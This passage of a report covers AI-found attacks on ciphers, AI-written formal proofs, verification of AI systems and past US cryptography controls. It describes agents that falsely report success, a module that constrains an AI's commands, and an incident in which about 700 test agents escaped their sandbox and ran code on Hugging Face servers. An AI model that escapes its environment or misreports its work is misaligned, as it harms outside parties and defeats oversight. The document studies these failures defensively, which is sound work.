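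The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For HAWK-256, a deliberately small version the designers published as a challenge, the expected number of operations fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times. Anyone can run the code and watch it recover a key. Larger versions remain impractical to attack because the running time is still exponential. The designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would remove much of the reason for using HAWK, which was attractive because it was compact. No deployed system was at risk, since HAWK was only a candidate and the attack does not carry over to other lattice schemes.

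The second July result concerns AES, the cipher that protects most stored data and internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles data by applying the same round of operations ten times. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos improved an existing attack on a seven-round version.

At first Mythos made little effort, writing that AES was too well studied for anyone to find something new. The researcher sent a few short messages urging it to look for original ideas and otherwise left it alone. Mythos found the key idea three days after the last message and refined it over several more days, producing a billion tokens in all. The work again cost about $100,000.

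Anthropic puts the speed-up at between 200 and 800 times, depending on how running time is measured. Since 2^7.6 is about 200 and 2^9.6 is about 800, this removes between 7.6 and 9.6 bits of security. The improved attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing under one key. At a trillion messages a second, this would take more than a trillion years. The new work does not reduce the number of messages required, which was already larger than the number of operations. The attack also applies to only seven rounds of the cipher, while real systems use at least ten.

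An attack on a version of a cipher with fewer rounds can still be a warning about the full cipher. Mythos also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop. The full 24 rounds are unaffected, but LEA has lost much more of its known margin than AES has. Anthropic expects AI to find more in lesser-used ciphers like LEA, many of which have had little expert scrutiny.

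### The November lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography in a public repository for formal mathematics. They matter more than the HAWK attack because they concern mathematical problems behind two US standards already in use, ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models produced the results and that the company had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication.

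Both standards depend on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many equations that those numbers satisfy. Anyone who knows school algebra can work out the secret, but if every equation is off by a small random amount, the problem seems to become very hard. The equations take up a lot of space, so the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA gave them a repeating algebraic structure that lets a short key stand for many equations. Cryptographers had long worried that an attacker might exploit this structure.

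One of the four papers attacks some structured versions of the problem with a quantum algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time. The best earlier attacks took exponential time or only slightly less. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026), and one called it theoretically surprising.

The formula for the running time can badly mislead someone who plugs in a real key size. For a fixed amount of one kind of structure, the time grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. Both standards use n = 256. If one ignores the constants and takes logarithms to base 2, the result is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ operations, which would be alarming. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated the actual number of operations. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on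 Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the smallest version of either standard. The smallest version of ML-KEM is meant to be about as hard to break as AES-128. For these key sizes, the new algorithm is far slower than existing attacks, which were already impractical.

The theorem also describes a speed-up that appears as n increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks of that size. CIRG still expects the attack to improve in the near future, and does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It recommends continuing to move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older schemes with far fewer resources.

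The other three papers helped the defence by strengthening the theoretical case for lattice schemes without the extra structure, which are slower but give an attacker less to exploit. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on those schemes, and no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice scheme. As Kang and Kim's work on provers implies, a failed search does not prove that no attack exists, but it is some evidence if outsiders know how hard the company looked. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they put in.

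### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier AI systems had overturned a much more general belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). It concerns how long it takes to find out whether a logical expression can be made true by choosing true or false for each of its variables. In the standard version, 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions with up to three variables each, such as "a or b or not c". Trying every possibility for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis stated that the time must grow exponentially, meaning that for some number δ above zero, no algorithm can solve every such problem in 2^(δn) steps.

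OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. Both companies provided formal proofs in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens. Mythos had used about seventy times as many tokens on seven-round AES. In the paper's title, 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

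Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that hundreds of other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer support that conclusion. The result has no direct effect on encryption, because the algorithm is faster than exhaustive search only on inputs too large for anyone to write down. Szeider calculated the threshold from OpenAI's own parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The version that achieves the main theorem's bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

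Suppose, for example, that an algorithm takes 2 to the power of 100n/√(log₂ n) steps. This is subexponential because the divisor grows without limit. But the algorithm is faster than trying all 2ⁿ possibilities only when √(log₂ n) exceeds 100, which requires n to be larger than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Such an algorithm may still be too slow to break a cipher. An attacker can write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but that problem needs variables for all the cipher's intermediate steps as well as for the 128 bits of the key. Suppose it has 10,000 variables. Trying every key takes 2¹²⁸ steps, so the algorithm would help only if the exponent in its running time were below 128, about one seventy-eighth of the number of variables. AES also has only three key sizes, so a theorem about how running time grows as problems become arbitrarily large does not by itself show that AES can be broken.

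The hypothesis also had not guaranteed that any cipher was safe. It implied that some 3-SAT problems were hard, but those produced by a particular cipher could still have been easy, so cryptographers kept testing each scheme directly.

The refutation led to new theoretical attacks. By the end of October, researchers in Bochum, including Akshima and Eike Kiltz, had posted a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem that protects many websites and most cryptocurrencies, as kjfriedo reported in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. By late November, a paper on the same kind of problem had caused enough alarm that 菅野, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, examined whether the widely used signature scheme ECDSA had really been broken. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a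 lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, extends the idea to structured lattices. It gives no key size at which the method would overtake conventional attacks, because the thresholds inherited from the 3-SAT work are astronomical. None of these papers gives an attacker a usable tool today, but they remove an old reason for confidence, and someone may yet find a version with smaller constants.

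### What formal proof contributed

Formal proof had a different part in each of these results, and had none in the two that came closest to ordinary codebreaking.

| Result | How people or AI found it | What supports it | Part played by formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | A general model read papers, reasoned and ran experiments | Code that recovers a key | None reported |
| Seven-round AES attack | A general model proposed ideas and tested them | Nearly a month of checking by two researchers | None reported |
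| Lattice papers | Unreleased general models | Lean proofs and outside cryptographers | Certified theorems, but not the cost of a real attack |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Internal general models | Lean proofs and expert reading of the statement | Certified the theorem, but not any practical speed |
| Refutation of Simon's algorithm | Three cryptographers | A computer-checked proof | Showed that a feared attack does not work |

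An attack that runs needs no formal proof, because a researcher can test it by picking a random key, hiding it from the program and seeing whether the program recovers it. The result is as hard to dispute as a proof check by Lean's kernel, and the test also covers practical details that a theorem leaves out. The LEA and small HAWK attacks passed this test.

Formal proof is most useful for a theorem about growth that nobody can test by experiment, provided experts agree on how to state it. The 3-SAT result fits this description. No computer could demonstrate the speed-up, and an error in a long new argument might have taken months to find. Checking the proof in Lean removed most of the doubt about the argument, but an expert still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the intended result. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found that the statement correctly expressed the result,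 but with a weaker bound than the paper's. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

The lattice papers require more of this reading. In Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the computer scientist Richard DeMillo warns that formal correctness does not show that the Lean theorems match every published claim. He links to a file in Anthropic's own repository that describes where they differ. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized papers, includes a similar warning.

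An attack like the one on seven-round AES is the most awkward case for formal proof, because nobody can run it and its main claim is about how much computation it needs. To state that claim in Lean, someone would have to define what counts as one operation, how much work a memory lookup adds and how often the attack may fail. The reported speed-up varies fourfold with choices of this kind. Lean's kernel could confirm that a calculation follows from the definitions, but cryptographers would have to judge whether the definitions describe a real machine. Estimates of the computation needed for lattice attacks are also difficult to prove, because they often depend on rules of thumb that experiments support but nobody has proved. In practice, formal proof helps least with deciding whether a discovery is dangerous.

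### What a rule on theorem provers would reach

A government might respond to these results by requiring a licence for AI systems that find formal proofs, but this would mostly fail to control the ability to attack encryption. The HAWK and AES attacks came from a general-purpose model using published papers and common mathematical software, and Olejnik and Naskrecki's agents relied on exact tests and ordinary code. The workshop slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) credit the recent leap to factors including step-by-step reasoning, tool use, very broad knowledge of the cryptographic literature, and spending on computing, all of which a company could keep after removing Lean from its systems.

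Supporters of the rule could reply that formal proof helps attackers indirectly, because developers train models on problems that Lean can check. Restricting Lean might therefore slow the growth of mathematical skill in general. But developers could still train models on numerical answers and on programs that pass tests, and current models are already good enough to find attacks.

The supporters' point about checking is stronger. It took about a month for people to believe the AES attack that Mythos had found in a week. If a prover could sort sound ideas from plausible mistakes in an hour, researchers could build on one theoretical attack after another much faster. The quick series of papers after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may be an early example. But faster checking would help defenders more than criminals or spies. Someone who wants to read other people's messages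 needs an attack that runs, and can test it by running it. Standards agencies and engineers, however, have to decide whether an alarming theorem is true before anyone can demonstrate it, as they did with Simon's draft in August.

A rule broad enough to catch Mythos would have to cover general models that can do advanced mathematics and write code, with or without Lean. It would cover the dangerous ability, but also much of the AI industry. A narrower rule could cover only the use of those models to search for weaknesses in encryption, and leave provers alone. The authorities would then have to distinguish that search from legitimate testing like the work that exposed HAWK's flaw before anyone relied on the scheme.

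## How provers check software and AI systems

Engineers can use the mathematical skills needed to find a flaw in a cipher to prove that a program has no flaw of a given kind. This is called formal verification, and it is the strongest reason to share provers widely. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested.

AI systems have made many such proofs easy to produce, and the hard part is now writing the specification, the formal statement of what a program is supposed to do.

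### From specification to checked proof

To verify software, an engineer writes a specification and a program. A person or a prover then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and the checker determines whether the proof is valid.

An insulin pump receives a request for a dose and must never deliver more than a limit the doctor chose. In Lean, a function that enforces this limit, along with its guarantee, could look like this.

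```lean
def safeDose (request limit : Nat) : Nat :=
  if request ≤ limit then request else limit

theorem safeDose_le_limit (request limit : Nat) :
    safeDose request limit ≤ limit := by
  unfold safeDose
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program, which returns the request if it is within the limit and the limit otherwise. The theorem's statement is the specification, which requires the result to be at most the limit for every request and every limit. In the proof, `unfold` replaces the function's name with its definition, `split` separates the two branches, and `omega` handles the arithmetic in each.

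Suppose a programmer replaces the function with one that always returns 0. The guarantee still holds, because 0 never exceeds the limit, and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the patient gets no insulin. A second requirement, that the function return any request within the limit unchanged, would rule out this program. The specification would still leave open what happens to a request above the limit. The pump could deliver the limit, or deliver nothing and sound an alarm, and choosing between these is a medical decision.

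Experts leave gaps like this too. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 programming-contest problems with specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing. The original specification accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete specifications, including this one, by altering correct answers and checking whether the specifications rejected the altered versions.

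Most useful programs also contain loops, and a proof cannot check a loop separately for every possible input. Instead, it relies on an invariant, a property that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. For example, a program can reverse the digits of 123 by repeatedly moving the last digit of one number to the end of another. The pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32), then (0, 321). The invariant is that moving the remaining digits in the same way gives the right answer. When the first number reaches 0, no digits are left to move, so the second number must be the answer. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 found this invariant without having seen the published proof and finished the 150-line Lean proof in about two minutes.

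### What seL4 and verified cryptography cost

The best-known verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each can reach. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) summarises the seL4 developers' proofs. They proved that the C code does what the specification requires, so it cannot crash or run into undefined behaviour. Later proofs of confidentiality and integrity show that a program cannot read or change another's data without permission.

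Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took about 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and one person-year for every 435 lines of C. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025), a blog post on microkernel research, questions what the ratio of proof to code shows, so person-years are probably the better measure of effort.

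Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new tools, and that repeating it would take under 10. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost at less than $400 per line of code, excluding one-off investments. An unverified kernel from a similar university setting cost a half to a third as much. Trustworthy Systems also quotes an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional high-level security certification, which gives less assurance.

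Cryptographic code suits verification because it is short, changes slowly and has a published standard as its specification. In *Proof Engineering*, Klein (2016) listed a verified version of HMAC, a method of detecting altered messages, from the widely used OpenSSL library. Klein, who led the seL4 proof, still judged verification too expensive for the mainstream. Since then, verified cryptography has reached ordinary users. Firefox includes code from HACL*, a verified library, and Chrome includes arithmetic routines that a tool called Fiat Cryptography generated together with their proofs. Such proofs show that the code computes what the standard defines. They do not show that the mathematical problem the scheme relies on is hard to solve, so correctly implemented code can still be insecure.

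### AI systems that write verified code

In May 2026, writing proofs looked like the main obstacle for AI. Xie and colleagues tested ten models on VeriContest, giving each one attempt per task. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote working code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. Given both the code and the specification, it wrote an acceptable proof for only 13.8%. It produced all three together for 6.8%. Feedback helped a great deal. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 reached 48.5% when it could revise its proof up to ten times using the verifier's error messages.

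By October the obstacle was gone, at least for problems of this kind. Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, a company whose tool translates Rust programs and their specifications into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems that the tool produced from 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. The model could submit each proof up to 40 times, but Lean accepted 71% on the first official check. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, later proved 1,146 of the theorems by itself.

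These programs are short, with a median of 33 lines, and the specifications came with the benchmark. Asymptotic does not yet know how well the result will apply to customers' code, for which somebody has to write the specification from scratch. Results on C, the language of seL4 and much other security-critical software, are older and weaker. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that a C verifier accepted 31.4% of 2,727 functions from three earlier models.

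*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without a ready-made specification, using 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In one, a plotting library cut off parts of a graph because it calculated the box around the graph from too few points. The formal specification requires every point to lie inside the box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a box a hundred times too large would pass.

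Working alone, Claude Opus 4.8 produced fixes that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the reports. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which a fix failed but the accepted human fix succeeded. Only 58.2% of the reports still had a fix for which the auditors found no such input. Supplying a correct specification raised the pass rate on the hidden tests to about 95%, but asking the model to write its own brought no improvement. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered only some of the required behaviour.

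A high verification rate can be very weak evidence that programs are correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced an earlier method for writing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of 164 coding problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the outputs, but 94.7% of those had no formal specification of the function's result. The method's prompt had asked for example answers, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. In a separate system that required a formal specification, 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

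The data on open-weight models are patchy. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gives the largest comparison, and *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) tested six open models on Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

| Test | Tasks | Best closed model | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark, Lean | 4,006 | GPT-5: 38.0% | GLM: 1.7%; DeepSeek: 0.1% |
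| Vericoding benchmark, Dafny | 157 | GPT-5: 76.4% | GLM: 50.9%; DeepSeek: 46.4% |
| VeriContest, code only | 1,006 | GPT-5.5: 97.5% | Best, DeepSeek V4 Pro: 92.1% |
| VeriContest, specification only | 1,006 | GPT-5.5: 57.2% | Best, DeepSeek V4 Pro: 12.1% |
| VeriContest, proof only, one attempt | 1,006 | GPT-5.5: 13.8% | Best, DeepSeek V4 Flash: 6.4% |
| VeriContest in Lean, with repeated attempts | 1,325 theorems | Claude Opus 5.5: 100% | Not tested |
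| Rocq proofs, one attempt | 100 | Not tested | 0% to 12% |
| seL4 theorems | 660 | Not tested on this set | AutoReal-Prover: 51.7% |

Open models came close to closed ones at ordinary programming but were far behind at writing specifications. The last row shows the effect of specialised training. Zhang and colleagues trained AutoReal-Prover from an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own machines. GPT-4 had earlier proved 27% of a different set of seL4 theorems. Because the October result came from closed models with repeated feedback, it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if open models had the same help.

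### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend these methods from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes the system's surroundings mathematically, a safety specification defines the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

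The insulin pump shows why a world model is needed. A dose within the doctor's limit can still be dangerous if the patient has skipped lunch, and the Lean theorem above cannot express that. A world model would describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with ranges for whatever doctors cannot measure exactly. The safety specification would require blood sugar to stay above a set minimum. The verifier would have to prove that the pump's controller keeps it there for every patient and every pattern of meals the model allows. An AI system could design the controller, because the proof would not depend on who designed it.

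This plan is reasonable for a machine with a narrow job. A general assistant is much harder to verify, because its effects depend on how people react to what it writes. Researchers have proved limited properties of small neural networks, but nobody can yet formally define honesty for a large language model, let alone prove that a model is honest.

A more modest plan is to check an AI system's commands without verifying the system itself. In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) put a simple rule-checking module between an AI system and the machine it controls. In their driving example, the AI can send commands only to this module, which compares them with human-written rules and replaces any unsafe command with a safe one. Digital signatures keep the AI from altering the rules or the module.

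Wang and colleagues assume that people can write adequate rules and that the AI cannot break the cryptography. They argue that if the standard hardness assumptions hold, even an infinitely intelligent AI would have to try every possible key. Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK, itself a signature scheme, shows how much their argument depends on that condition. Anyone who relies on such a module would need to keep testing its cryptography with the strongest AI available.

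### FormalJudge

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses formal logic to review what an AI agent has done. Developers often give this job to a second language model, which reads a record of the agent's actions and decides whether the agent behaved safely. That model can overlook a rule, make an arithmetic mistake or accept a false excuse. FormalJudge instead asks the model smaller questions and leaves the logic to a solver.

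Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, and adds that if they fly, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. FormalJudge then works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the facts that matter: whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.
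2. Ordinary code reads what it can from the booking records, and the model extracts the rest.
3. The model writes the rules in Dafny. The cost must not exceed the budget, and if there is a flight, check-in must not come before arrival.
4. An automatic solver called Z3 tests the rules. The cost of $750 is within the budget, but the date rule fails, so the verdict is "unsafe".

The verdict is right, but the date rule is weaker than the request. A hotel booked from 17 March would pass, although the user wanted one from the 16th. Z3 cannot detect this because it checks the booking only against the rule.

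Zhou and colleagues tested the method on seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. The ranges below show each method's lowest and highest accuracy across those models.

| Benchmark | Plain AI judge | AI judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: harmful actions | 53–72% | 59–72% | 72–84% |
| VitaBench: users' requirements | 59–74% | 62–76% | 64–82% |
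| Deceivers: false reports of success | 61–71% | 70–80% | 90–97% |

In another test, a judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by an agent ten times its size with over 90% accuracy. Sending agents the rules they had broken raised Claude Opus 4.5's safety score from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds of revision, though a small Qwen model reached only 49.4%.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of three AI models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so a mistake that the judge shared with the panel would count as a correct answer. It is also uncertain how much formal proof contributed. Each FormalJudge verdict concerns one finished record with fixed values, and an ordinary program could compare 750 with 800 just as reliably, although Zhou and colleagues argue that Python checks can contain unnoticed bugs and miss unusual cases. Much of the improvement may come from making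 the model break a large question into small ones. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the steps where the language model chooses the rules or extracts the facts.

### Incomplete specifications, wrong models and unending rulebooks

No formula captures everything that people mean by harm. If a strong model often leaves out part of what a single bug fix should do, a complete specification for a general assistant is very far off. But a proof can be useful without a complete specification. The seL4 proofs rule out whole classes of break-in, even though they do not show that the programs running on the kernel are harmless. The practical danger is that a company will prove a narrow property and its customers will think the whole product has been proven safe.

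World models can also be wrong. Kang and Kim give an example from July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated test environment. The agents could fetch software packages from a registry, and they found that they could also make it send requests to other servers. About 700 of them used this route to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. Kang and Kim point out that if OpenAI had proved the environment secure using a model in which the registry could only fetch packages, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

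Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the model wide margins and by switching the real system to a safe state when it departs from the model. They can also concentrate on well-understood components, such as a processor running a small program. Somebody still has to compare the model with the real system, since no proof can do that.

The third limit is a theorem that no finite rulebook can certify every safe program without also admitting unsafe ones. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), Pérez-Acle imagines an AI system that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must keep out any program that would ever "open the safe". One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is harmless only if there is no such number, as Goldbach's conjecture claims. More generally, a program can run any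 computation and open the safe when the computation stops. A rulebook that certified every harmless program would therefore identify every computation that never stops, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can do this.

It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. As Kang and Kim explain, the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but an engineer usually needs to check only one. The gatekeeper can also reject any program that comes without a proof. Linux similarly rejects small programs that users want to run inside its kernel if its verifier cannot show that they are safe.

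The gatekeeper also rejects some harmless programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments on tiny model programs, a crude rule that banned the forbidden instruction altogether admitted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better provers reduce the number of harmless programs rejected, because an AI system that can write a program can often write its safety proof as well.

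Testing cannot replace proof when the programmer may be hostile. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs, and 128 steps were enough to expose every known unsafe one. But a program written to defeat a particular test can wait until the test is over before doing anything unsafe, so a clean test record from an untrusted AI system is weak evidence of safety.

The most promising targets are therefore the parts around an AI system: the kernel that isolates it, the module that checks its commands, and the code that encrypts its communications. Kang and Kim recommend designing these parts so that a safety proof exists before anyone switches the system on.

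### What each restriction would cut

Most restrictions on provers would leave existing proofs intact but make it harder to write new proofs and repair old ones. Whenever developers change the seL4 kernel, they have to update its proofs, so verified software can lose its guarantee if nobody can keep its proofs up to date.

| Restriction | Verification work it would cut | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
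| Closing model weights | Proofs about code that its owner cannot send outside; research that retrains or inspects a prover | Work through online services or with models people already have |
| Closing online access | Cheap proofs and specifications from the strongest models | Work inside AI companies or with open models |
| Nationality rules | International projects; university teams with foreign members | Work by approved users; sharing of finished proofs if the rules exempt them |
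| Topic filters on cryptography | Proofs about encryption code and protocols | Most other verification |

Closed weights would be hardest on organisations that handle sensitive code. Zhang and colleagues built AutoReal-Prover partly because companies doing industrial verification often need to run a model on their own premises, for security as well as cost. They could build it only because the Qwen model it is based on was open. FormalJudge also used open Qwen models to test small judges on larger agents.

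Losing online access would affect more people. A proof costs about a dollar, so a volunteer who maintains a small open-source library could verify its most delicate functions for less than the price of a laptop. Without the strongest models, that volunteer might still get many of the proofs from an open model. Specifications would be a bigger problem, because the best open model on VeriContest wrote correct specifications about a fifth as often as GPT-5.5 did.

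Nationality rules suit this work poorly because it draws on researchers from several countries. Researchers in Australia created seL4, the proof assistant they used came from Cambridge and Munich, and Zhang's team is mostly at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. A country that barred these researchers from its provers would lose some of their help with software that its own companies run.

Filters that block requests about cryptography would hinder people who defend software. Zhang and colleagues also tried AutoReal-Prover on 451 theorems from three security projects, and it proved 53.9% of them. One project concerns Kyber, the design that became the ML-KEM standard, and the others concern RSA signatures and elliptic curves. A proof that one of these schemes is sound uses the same mathematical objects as an attack on it, so a crude filter would block both. The maintainers of cryptographic libraries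 would then have to use weaker tools on some of the code where mistakes matter most.

Open access to provers can help attackers. A prover sometimes fails to verify a function because the function has a bug, so an attacker can run the same prover on other people's software to look for bugs. Restricting access would make this harder, but the bugs would remain for anyone who could find them another way.

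The leading AI companies would probably lose least from controls, since they could keep using their own models unless a rule also covered internal use. Open-source maintainers rarely have lawyers to apply for a licence or a sales contact to ask for an exemption. Safety researchers outside the companies could still recheck any proof a company chose to publish. They would find it much harder to write a stricter specification and test the company's system against it, so the companies would largely decide which safety properties anyone examined.

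## How governments tried to control cryptography from the 1970s to 2000

Governments have tried several of these restrictions on encryption before. Until the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, had a near-monopoly on encryption. Then university researchers began inventing and publishing ciphers. Over the next 25 years US officials tried to hold back first the research and then the products, using arms-export rules, patent law, research grants, technical standards and persuasion.

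### The letter from Joseph Meyer

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key in private. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT invented RSA, a public-key scheme whose security relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

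By then the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper, had received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. He warned that papers on encryption fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and that publishing them could lead to prosecution. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters from *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that a Senate committee concluded he had written the letter on his own initiative. However, NSA officials had been considering using the rules in the same way.

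Meyer's reading of the law had some basis. ITAR covered technical data about military equipment as well as the equipment itself, and sharing that data with a foreign national could count as an export even inside the United States. A talk at an open conference might therefore need a licence. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a 1982 meeting of optical engineers at which the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers.

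The cryptographers were harder to stop. MIT's researchers briefly paused distribution of the RSA paper while lawyers looked into the matter, then resumed. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was probably legal, and that the university would defend him if he were prosecuted but could not go to jail for him. Two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present their work at an IEEE symposium that October. The lawyer thought a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case, so Hellman spoke for them while they stood on stage. The government took no action. Meyer's threat had relied on uncertainty about the law, and it lost most of its force once two universities were willing to have the law tested in court.

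### Secrecy orders on patents

Patent law gave officials more control. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency thinks a patent would harm national security, it can have the Patent Office withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and officials can renew it. The Act applies whether or not the government paid for the invention.

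George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office forbade him to reveal the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they had planned to sell. After public protests and considerable press coverage, officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

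Most inventors who received secrecy orders got no press coverage. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, told Congress that the agency had sponsored 260 secrecy orders and had rescinded 62 of them in a single year. *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* could not determine how many other inventors the prospect of an order had discouraged.

The system had one large gap because it began only when an inventor filed an application. If researchers published first, as RSA's inventors did, the government could no longer keep the invention secret.

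### Grants and voluntary review

Since most academic cryptographers depended on public grants, the NSA also tried to influence who got them. In 1977 its representatives visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much basic research. The NSF agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but would not accept unexplained objections.

Reviewing grant proposals is a poor way to stop discoveries, because nobody knows yet what the research will find. The NSA had already approved the grant that paid for some of the work on RSA. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, Rivest's application was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat".

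In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the probable results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously damage national security. The NSA offered to fund the work instead. Adleman feared it would then classify the results, and the story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the moment to what Los Alamos had been for physicists and the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA had been for biologists. The White House decided that both the NSF and the NSA would fund cryptography. Adleman got the NSF grant, but its terms required him to report any result that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to that wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

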